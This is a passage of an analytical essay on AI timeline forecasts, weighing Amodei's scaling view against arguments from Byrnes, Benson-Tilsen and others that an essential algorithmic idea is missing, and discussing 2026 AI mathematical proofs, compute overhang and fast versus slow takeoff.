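Amodei accepts that this is a "genuine puzzle" but guesses that it doesn't matter. A model starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, so he places pre-training between evolution and learning during a lifetime. A trained model can also learn from its *context*, the text it is given, without further training. He places this between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

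This analogy makes models' need for so much data look less like a flaw, but it doesn't show that they learn well enough from context. Patel asked why, if they do, companies pay for training environments to teach models to use Slack or a web browser. A capable new employee picks up Slack in an afternoon. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalize and isn't trying to cover every skill, just as pre-training isn't meant to cover every sentence.

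People outside the labs could partly test that answer. If Amodei is right, models should get steadily better at software that no training environment covered, and each new skill should need less special training than the last. If several years from now labs still have to build an environment for each new program, Patel's objection will look much stronger.

Patel also gave the example of his human video editors, who learn his taste and his audience's preferences over months. Language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he can't coach them to improve as he would a person. Amodei pointed to programming, where few users complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company, because it can read the codebase. Patel thought programming was a special case because the codebase serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei thought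 the same example showed that a model can learn a job by reading, as long as the information is available.

They are both partly right. A million tokens is days or weeks of reading for a person, which is plenty for many jobs. But a lot of what a video editor learns isn't written down, and Patel thought six months of experience might need a context of 10 or 100 million tokens. He noted that contexts grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then grew much more slowly. He also said users find that models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem, since labs must train models on longer contexts and have enough chip memory to run them. He also saw a good chance that labs would solve continual learning within a year or two, though he thought AI might not need it to reach the country of geniuses.

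Patel also doubted the evidence from inside the labs. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and estimated that coding models sped up its work by 15 to 20% in total, compared with about 5% six months earlier. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that is almost the same, a factor of 1.15 or 1.2 for AI progress as a whole. These gains are real but modest for a technology supposedly a year or two from its endpoint.

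Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if Amodei believed all this. Amodei said he was much surer of the technology than of how quickly customers would pay for it. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold annually, to roughly $10 billion a year. Two more years like that would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But the company has to order data centers a year or two ahead, and if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue but took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. That is reasonable, so we can't learn much about his confidence in the technology from what Anthropic spends.

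### Kaplan's figures

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis comes from Amodei's own company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Kaplan thought outsiders had usually overestimated these figures.

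His co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point that day. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more compute.

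Anthropic once expected to rely more on model size. In a note that Willison (2025) published, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be "much bigger". Some probably were, but a year and a half later, most new Claude models were still below 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had just published OpenAI's record of *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better. Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index:

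| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. The index rose by 15.5 points while the loss stayed the same. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than GPT-4o, but scored only 10 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain at nearly equal loss, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

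These figures support Amodei's claim that reinforcement learning is a second thing to scale, but pre-training has progressed less regularly than he suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then began to fall quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that it fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on. If the curve is right, pre-training was far from exhausted, as Amodei said in February, but nobody could have predicted its recent speed by extending the earlier trend.

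### Do many small algorithmic gains fit?

Kaplan's statement seems to contradict the hypothesis, because Amodei thinks clever techniques matter little, while Kaplan, his chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have mattered most. *My picture of the present in AI* also attributes perhaps 60 or 80% of AI progress to algorithms.

Part of the conflict is about what counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques, because they let a model reach the same ability with less computation. But data quality is third on Amodei's list and the training objective is fifth, so if Kaplan uses the term this broadly, some of the progress he describes is what Amodei predicted. People can also mistake engineering progress for growth in computation alone. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers do a lot of work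 to keep ever larger groups of chips busy, which an outsider would not see.

Computation also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research computation<sup>0.45</sup>

In this model, a company that quadruples its research computation without adding any labor makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic certainly has the computation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers,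 but plenty is left for experiments. This fits Kaplan's view that computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

Some algorithms help much more at larger scales. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives estimates of how much computation the transformer saved compared with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. It saved about 6-fold in very small training runs, 28-fold in runs a hundred times larger, and perhaps 91-fold at the scale of 2017. So more computation made the transformer far more valuable. But a 91-fold saving also equals more than three years of growth in computation at fourfold a year, which is a lot for one technique. Amodei wrote his document after the transformer was invented, so his hypothesis may hold only for a field that already has a good enough design.

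Progress from better algorithms is hard to separate from progress from more computing power, even in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. Its old algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the 2026 model, so the company credits the new algorithms with a 3.3-fold gain. But if it had trained the new algorithms with only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the old ones could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The gain at that scale is 2.5-fold, and the rest of the 3.3 appeared only because the company also scaled up. Davidson thinks the difference is usually small for companies that measure every few months.

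Many small gains therefore fit Amodei's forecast better than they fit his explanation for it. If hundreds of researchers each find an improvement of a few percent, and no single one is essential, progress is about as predictable as progress from buying chips. Forecasters can extrapolate effective compute without knowing what the next improvement will be. But together the techniques still matter a great deal, and a lab that stopped looking for them and only bought chips would fall behind.

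Reinforcement learning for reasoning is harder to classify. Khoja and Hiscott count the first reasoning models as a "standard breakthrough", which is more than ordinary engineering. Amodei can fairly reply that reinforcement learning was on his list years earlier, but the list didn't show when it would start to work for language models, or that it would then roughly double the pace of progress. A list broad enough to include every later success also reveals little about what is still missing.

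Continual learning could be a better test, because Amodei made his prediction before anyone had solved it. If longer contexts and more training close this gap by early 2028, that will be evidence for the hypothesis. If closing it takes a new way of learning, Amodei could still be right about the date, but he would have been wrong that AI needed no new ideas.

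## Why do others think an essential discovery is still missing?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. He doesn't think more training and better engineering will close the remaining gaps, and he expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, or even AGI as he understands it. By his definition, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion of revenue a year with no human help.

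Others think many separate problems remain. The two groups could expect the same average wait and still make very different forecasts. Suppose one idea is missing, and finding it takes ten years on average, with the same chance of success at any time. The chance of finding it within two years is then 18%, and the chance that it takes more than twenty is 14%. Now suppose five ideas are missing, researchers have to find them one after another, and each takes two years on average. The average wait is still ten years, but the chance of finding all five within two years is 0.4%, and the chance that it takes more than twenty is 3%.

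### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with random settings and learns everything from vision to running a company. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah.

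Byrnes therefore expects a real AGI to learn new jobs by itself, just as a person can get much better at steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. He sees the labs' growing computation and engineering as workarounds for not having an algorithm that can learn this way. He guesses that the right algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that labs were using to train language models in 2022. He also infers that the change would be very sudden, though that inference requires further assumptions.

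The genome's small size also counts against Amodei's suggestion that pre-training partly does for a model what evolution did for a baby's brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. That is far too little to hold the detailed knowledge that a large model learns from trillions of words, so what evolution gives a baby must be mostly a good way of learning.

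The genome is weaker evidence that the missing idea is simple enough to find soon. The code that trains a language model is much smaller than a genome, so the genome's limit of 750 megabytes rules out very little. Even a short algorithm can also be extremely hard to discover.

Byrnes thinks an essential discovery could still be missing despite the money at stake. He concedes that hugely profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but cites a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. In science, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from statistics, until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He thought that even billions of dollars might not have produced a proof,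 and that the proof might still look elegant in hindsight.

### Concepts that don't grow

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, thinks language models lack the ability to rework a concept to fit a new situation. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he describes them as having "fixed, partial concepts", which they can combine in new ways and use to draw new conclusions. A person who talks sensibly about a mathematical object can usually recognize it in an unfamiliar setting, or work out what happens if it loses one of its properties. Benson-Tilsen thinks we can't assume the same of a language model that talks sensibly about the object, because labs train these models on short tasks that are easy to score and have plenty of examples.

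He debated this in 2025 with another AI safety researcher, Abram Demski, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* There he calls the missing ability "originary" thinking. To have an idea in an originary way is to be its source, even if someone else had it first. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word, while a language model copies the concept from people who already have it. His overall argument has five steps:

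1. General intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas.
2. Computers don't contain those ideas by default, just as piles of steel aren't bridges by default.
3. There isn't strong evidence that we have all or most of the ideas.
4. So we should be quite uncertain about when AGI will come.
5. That means spreading the probability over a long period.

His endpoint is an AI that affects the world as humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out. In the earlier essay, he put the median arrival date at around 2075 and the chance of arrival in the first 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10%, but warned that he had almost no idea how much understanding was missing. In the debate, he put the chance that the labs' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%. Demski put the chance of AGI by then at 60%.

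Most of the disagreement is about step 3, because many people take the models themselves as the evidence. Benson-Tilsen replies that these people draw only half of the conclusion they should. If a model does something impressive, we should conclude that models are smarter than we thought, but also that the task needed less general intelligence than we thought, which is roughly what happened with chess.

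Benson-Tilsen also distrusts claims that AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory or continual learning. Researchers may find something that deserves the name but has little of the power. For example, a program that learns a game by playing against itself uses self-play, and evolution is arguably self-play too, but much richer. So if a lab announces continual learning by early 2028, as Amodei thinks likely, people will still have to check whether the model can learn a job over months as an employee does.

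### A long list of problems

In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written in late 2024, the software engineer Steve Newman compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific because he thinks it is moving very fast and still has a very long way to go. He points out that people mostly test AI on tasks that need little background and have clear answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on. Nobody was testing whether AI could run a classroom of eight-year-olds or turn around a struggling team.

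Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything, but has never faced an opponent or had a teammate. He expected AI to need several more breakthroughs like the one behind the first reasoning models, and thought researchers might not be able to identify the problems until they ran into them. A reader objected that some of his examples show a lack of access rather than a lack of intelligence. For instance, an AI can't reminisce with your old friend because it hasn't seen your messages. The objection holds for reminiscing, but it doesn't explain much about the classroom example.

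Another writer, Yarrow, is more willing to name the problems. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists six:

- Hierarchical planning, or breaking a task into smaller tasks that contain smaller tasks still.
- Continual learning.
- Learning from video, which has no neat units like words to predict.
- Data efficiency, or learning from a few examples.
- Generalization, or coping with things unlike the training data.
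- Reliability.

On data efficiency, Yarrow cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 human games, about 18 years of continuous play, and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. On generalization, Yarrow cites image models that recognized objects in ordinary positions 99.6% of the time. When researchers rotated the objects into odd positions, such as turning a folding chair upside down, accuracy fell to 67.1%.

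Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37% of such jobs. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90%. Such an improvement looks small on a benchmark of single steps, but it can determine whether anyone trusts the system to work alone.

Yarrow concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and that nobody can say much about the time after that. Yarrow's weakest claim is that language models had made "no progress" on any of the six. A commenter pointed to OpenAI's o3 model, which did well on the first ARC-AGI test, which requires finding a pattern from a few examples. o3 needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, but GPT-3 would probably have failed with a trillion. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 make the "no progress" claim look even weaker.

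The lists don't show how hard the problems are. Khoja and Hiscott also list continual learning and visual understanding, but they think ordinary engineering can close most of the gaps they identify. The problems may also be related. If six independent problems each have an 80% chance of being solved within ten years, the chance of solving all six in that time is 26%. But a better way of learning might improve data efficiency, generalization and continual learning together, as Byrnes would expect his missing core to do. The chance of solving all six would then be much higher.

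### The 2025 survey

Many AI researchers had similar doubts, at least before the latest models. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes a survey of 475 people. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. van der Weij notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked at companies. The panel also named familiar gaps, which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists as long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, and causal reasoning.

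Respondents weren't asked whether AGI is far away, though people often cite the 76% as if most experts had said it is. Someone who expected one more advance like the reasoning models within a year could reasonably have answered "very unlikely", because a new training method isn't just scaling. The question also doesn't separate people who think one deep idea is missing from people who think twenty ordinary ones are. And since the report came out in March 2025, the respondents hadn't seen GPT-5, let alone Astra.

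### Demski's replies

Demski accepts much of Benson-Tilsen's description of the models of early 2025. When he discussed category theory, an abstract area of mathematics, with a language model, it explained the textbook material well but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. When he wanted a new theorem proved, the model usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. But he suspected that training had taught models to give an answer even when they were stuck, and that better training could fix this. He seems to have been right, since by late 2026 models were proving new theorems in a form that a computer can check.

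Another participant in the debate compared AI research to whack-a-mole, because a new shortcoming appears whenever researchers fix an old one. Demski agreed that this might happen but didn't think it would stop the labs, because they can try again as often as they like when a fix fails, and because AI can help fix the remaining shortcomings if it gets good enough at programming and AI research.

Benson-Tilsen answered that the important ideas don't come faster just because researchers have more time. He said that most people never have one, while a few geniuses have several. He granted that AI could speed up the relevant research, but thought it unlikely to more than double its pace. Demski wondered why AI should depend on such rare ideas, when an ordinary expert in many fields, such as rocket engines, can make several useful improvements in a career.

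They also disagreed about data. Demski had changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, the models reached roughly the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen asked why anyone should be impressed by models so much worse than the leading ones. But if the transformer could learn only by memorizing, it shouldn't have reached even that level with so little text. Demski thought a bigger effort might reach GPT-4's level. The challenge shows that labs could build models that need less data, but not that those models could learn as efficiently as people.

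Demski's best objection is that Benson-Tilsen's argument resembles the "god of the gaps", in which people credit God with whatever science hasn't explained yet. In one experiment, a model trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski saw a little creativity in this, while Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a name to concepts it already had. That may be so, but if every success shows only that the task didn't need real creativity, no success can count against the theory. Demski asked what the theory predicted and suggested a benchmark for analogies as one test.

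### Nine parts out of ten

You can also accept that something essential is missing and still expect AGI soon. If engineers have built nine of a technology's ten components, they are presumably closer to finishing it than when they started, even if they have made no progress on the tenth. The earlier components may also make the last one easier. Now that language models exist, a modest change to how a transformer learns might be enough to build AGI, whereas researchers might otherwise have needed a complete theory of thinking.

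This is a fair reply to anyone who infers a long wait only from the lack of progress on one problem. But the last of ten components can still take longer than the other nine, and what looks like one missing component may turn out to be ten more.

### Two proofs as tests of originality

In autumn 2026, AI solved two problems that seemed to call for real originality. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and many rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity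 theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the construction in the proof to be completely new.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only copy. By Benson-Tilsen's own definition, any novel idea is originary, because there was nobody to copy it from. He could still say that the construction combines existing concepts in a new way, which he always allowed that models could do. But then it is hard to say what would count as a new concept, and a lot of human mathematics would not qualify either.

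The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed a different test in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He reasoned that models couldn't yet be better than all people at all of mathematics, because they are so fast that, if they were, there would already have been a flood of results. Something like a flood came two months later, though OpenAI's model answered only 372 of about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

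The other result concerned the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the whole proof through Lean and the parts the theorems depend on through a second, independent checker. Neither found an error.

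Few people expected the Riemann proof. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Terence Tao said in October that AI couldn't make headway on the problem and that something beyond current AI was needed. He suggested that people and AI together might make progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later and, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, used no new kind of mathematics. If one of the world's best mathematicians could be so wrong about what a mathematical problem needed, we should be cautious when AI researchers say that AGI needs a new paradigm.

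The proof also complicates Byrnes's analogy, which used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem could resist enormous effort and still have an elegant solution. The hypothesis did resist people for more than 160 years, but its first proof is far from elegant. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "We don't even know why the theorem is true." Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching much further ahead than any person could. A short proof may still exist, but the first one took a huge amount of work, and AGI could be reached the same way.

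The critics' best response is that Claude didn't do it alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that it couldn't have, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge's own statement, quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), partly supports this. Alpöge says that he had set them on the path of combining two quite different ideas from a simpler problem, and had found the right place to apply those ideas. Claude began to leave him "in awe" only after that, so the most original step may have been his. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis, and it produced a related result but no proof. That might show how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, but AI can also improve a lot in three months.

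### Long projects in unfamiliar settings

In February 2026, Byrnes said that he used to predict language models would "plateau", but that this had never been the right word. He now thinks they will keep improving, but that in some respects they will never match a human brain. Chess engines, similarly, keep getting better at chess without getting better at anything else.

His main example is building new concepts on top of other new concepts. He thought a language model might be able to invent schemes, a central idea in modern geometry, if it already had everything leading up to them. But he didn't think it could then explore schemes for months and develop a whole field from them, because the new knowledge would exist only in its context and not in the model itself. He also didn't expect millions of models, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new data, to invent science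 as people did.

The Riemann proof is evidence against part of this. At a guess of ten tokens a line, the proof is about 170 million tokens long, far more than the context of a million or so that Patel and Amodei were discussing. Claude must have stored results outside itself and built on them later. But Lean rejects every faulty step. Byrnes worries that models that learn from their own conclusions will sometimes be wrong, become confident in their mistakes, and make more mistakes because of them. A company or a classroom has nothing like Lean to stop this. An AI that manages a team badly might not find out for a year, and even then might not know which decision was bad.

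He also suggested a testable case. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange and complicated programming language and put none of it online, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would be worse at using it than he was. This would test his view better than proving another famous theorem would, because the model would have no literature to draw on. If models learned such languages as quickly as their inventors, and kept improving over months of use, most of his case against them would fail.

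The proofs also make it more plausible that AI itself will find whatever is missing. In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to help find it only in the way other software does. That now looks like an underestimate, after Claude "far outpaced" an expert on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI.

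Benson-Tilsen had given a reason to doubt that AI research has such a test. Evolution could select a small change to the brain that helped only after twenty years of learning, while labs mostly train models on short tasks. If the missing algorithm shows its advantage only after years of experience, each experiment will be slow, even if an AI runs it. But if Byrnes is right that the algorithm can reach human level on one gaming graphics card, a lab with a million chips could try a huge number of candidates.

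## Does a missing discovery make a sudden jump more likely?

An idea can be essential to AI and still take years to have a large effect. People who think AI lacks such an idea often expect a sudden jump once someone has it, reasoning that if one discovery separates today's systems from AGI, making it should cover the whole remaining distance. But the blogger Scott Alexander's timeline in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts the transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022, and a lot of engineering and computation went into the years between.

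### The one-algorithm argument

AI Impacts makes the case for a jump in an argument it calls "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people might discover it in a few steps, or even one. If it is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress on some measure people care about. So if intelligence is simple, AI should improve in a few big jumps. The group's reasons for suspecting that intelligence is simple include how quickly it evolved, and the possibility that many other intellectual tasks mostly require the same thinking as playing Go.

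If nobody has found the algorithm yet, its discovery could cause a sudden jump. If deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, already is the algorithm, most of the remaining work is to build enough hardware, which usually brings gradual progress. Amodei's view is close to the second, and he expects a soft takeoff. Byrnes thinks the algorithm is still missing and expects a very sharp takeoff. Both think intelligence is fairly simple, so simplicity by itself doesn't predict a jump.

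AI Impacts considers the argument weak because simple inventions have rarely caused large discontinuities. It would change its mind if intelligence proved unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions proved to cause jumps more often than its research has found. This is a fair starting point for someone with no specific evidence about intelligence, but it is a weaker answer to Byrnes, who thinks the brain gives him such evidence.

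### From apes to humans

Some of the evidence about brains comes from how quickly humans became so different from apes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses this evidence as part of a long dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the 2000s, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. About seven million years of intermediate steps separate chimps from humans, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, Alexander's starting point. AI research is about 70 years old, so if AI followed the same schedule, it would go from chimp level to human level in about a year. Alexander admits that the comparison is forced.

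Chimps have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimps. Only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change to a brain can sometimes produce many new abilities at once.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing as chimps. There could easily have been simple changes that would have made them much better at technology, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such easy improvements early.

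AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that much of humans' success may come less from individual intelligence than from language, which lets people share inventions. That would weaken the analogy further. Language models learn from what billions of people have written, so AI may already have some of this advantage.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected human brains for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can build nuclear power plants. To him, this shows that some fairly small change makes a mind much more general, whatever evolution was selecting for. He grants that progress may look different when people aim for generality directly.

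Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1*, the essay in which Byrnes makes his case, also objected that evolution keeps a change only if it helps (or at least does little harm) right away. The brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many pieces that were useful one at a time, so it can't have been useless until the last piece arrived. Someone replied that researchers needn't add the pieces in the order evolution did. If you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, your copy may do nothing until you add the last piece, even though engineers developed the original from cruder engines that worked.

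Alexander came to think the chimp analogy shouldn't carry much weight, which seems right. It is decent evidence that a small change can bring a large gain, but poor evidence about whether AI companies will find such a change all at once.

### Computing power that waits for the idea

The overhang argument doesn't depend on evolution. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a forecast that several AI researchers had made in some form. They expected computers more powerful than the brain to become cheap within a few decades and the software for human-level AI to follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it.

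In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the work, Sandberg takes this criticism seriously. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suggests that the necessary inventions have to come one after another, so adding people doesn't help much, and ten thousand researchers working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

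The two men then argue that how much spare computing power there is when human-level AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. If it is hardware, the first such system will need about the biggest computer its makers can afford, and they won't be able to run many copies until they get more chips. If it is software, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough to run such a system. Once somebody writes the program, there will be enough computing power to run many copies, or a larger or faster version, immediately. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, makes the same point about speed.

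A simple calculation shows how quickly the spare capacity could build up. Suppose a project's budget could already pay for the hardware to run one human-level AI, but the software comes later. If the hardware that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, then

copies the project can run at once = 2<sup>years of delay ÷ 2</sup>

A delay of ten years gives 32 copies, twenty years gives about 1,000, and forty years about a million. This is why Shulman and Sandberg expected an early arrival to be gradual and a late one to be sudden. Sandberg thought it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity" (a period of runaway AI progress).

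This argument for a jump depends more clearly than the others on how many years away the endpoint is. But it assumes that no program nearly as good is using the hardware in the meantime. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player that can be copied onto millions of computers at almost no cost. This doesn't cause a jump in how well the world plays music, because most of those computers already have a slightly worse audio player. Cheap copying can make a jump bigger only if the new program is much better than the old ones.

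Human-level AI could therefore arrive late but smoothly. If the software improves through many small inventions, each year's programs will run on that year's hardware, and no large surplus of computing power will build up before human-level AI arrives. Companies already use today's data centers to train and run language models, so a new algorithm running on the same chips would add only the difference between what it could do and what the language models were already doing.

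### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes thinks that difference will be enormous. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so his guess of a thousandth of the 2022 level, on a single gaming graphics card, comes to 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. According to a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, so Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. Tens of thousands of people and groups could afford to try it. He also expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of these AIs, which would be a huge overhang.

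Byrnes also estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, so a team of fifteen could do the work in two years at most. He reads AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI gradually takes over AI research, as needing millions of person-years to cross the same gap, which is tens of thousands of times more. In calendar time, he expects the change to take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run could produce the first version anyone finds impressive and then pass the level of superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

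He gives several reasons for thinking that so little work would remain:

- Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which brings quick gains but becomes less helpful near the limits of human knowledge. The new kind of AI would have to work things out for itself from the start, and an AI that could do this up to human level could probably keep going.
- AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person and much less to go far beyond it.
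- Once the algorithm worked, researchers could make it larger and faster, and could combine what different copies had learned.
- Neuroscientists have written about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would help researchers who got stuck.

Byrnes puts the arrival of the new paradigm 5 to 25 years away, and he starts counting the 30 person-years only when the new AI does something impressive that language models can't do. In 2025 a new kind of AI might have qualified by carrying out a modest research project on its own, but by the end of 2026 language models had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. As language models improve, the count starts later, with less work left to do, so his estimate could be correct partly because of where he starts counting. AI as a whole would then jump less than "from unimpressive to superintelligent" suggests, since people would already have very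 capable language models.

### Christiano's slightly worse version

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument against a jump. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still transform the world. The better version would then enter an economy that AI had already changed, and compete with AI that was almost as good.

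Christiano predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, as Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though most people would find it alarmingly fast. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

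Investment is a large part of his view. If a somewhat useful AI earns money, companies will spend more on improving it and will soon find whatever improvements are cheap and effective. AI Impacts illustrates the same idea with guns. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 meters a second, and current guns reach only 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times more to reach 500. When one succeeds, bullet speed jumps, but the gun may cost so much that buyers hardly get more for their money.

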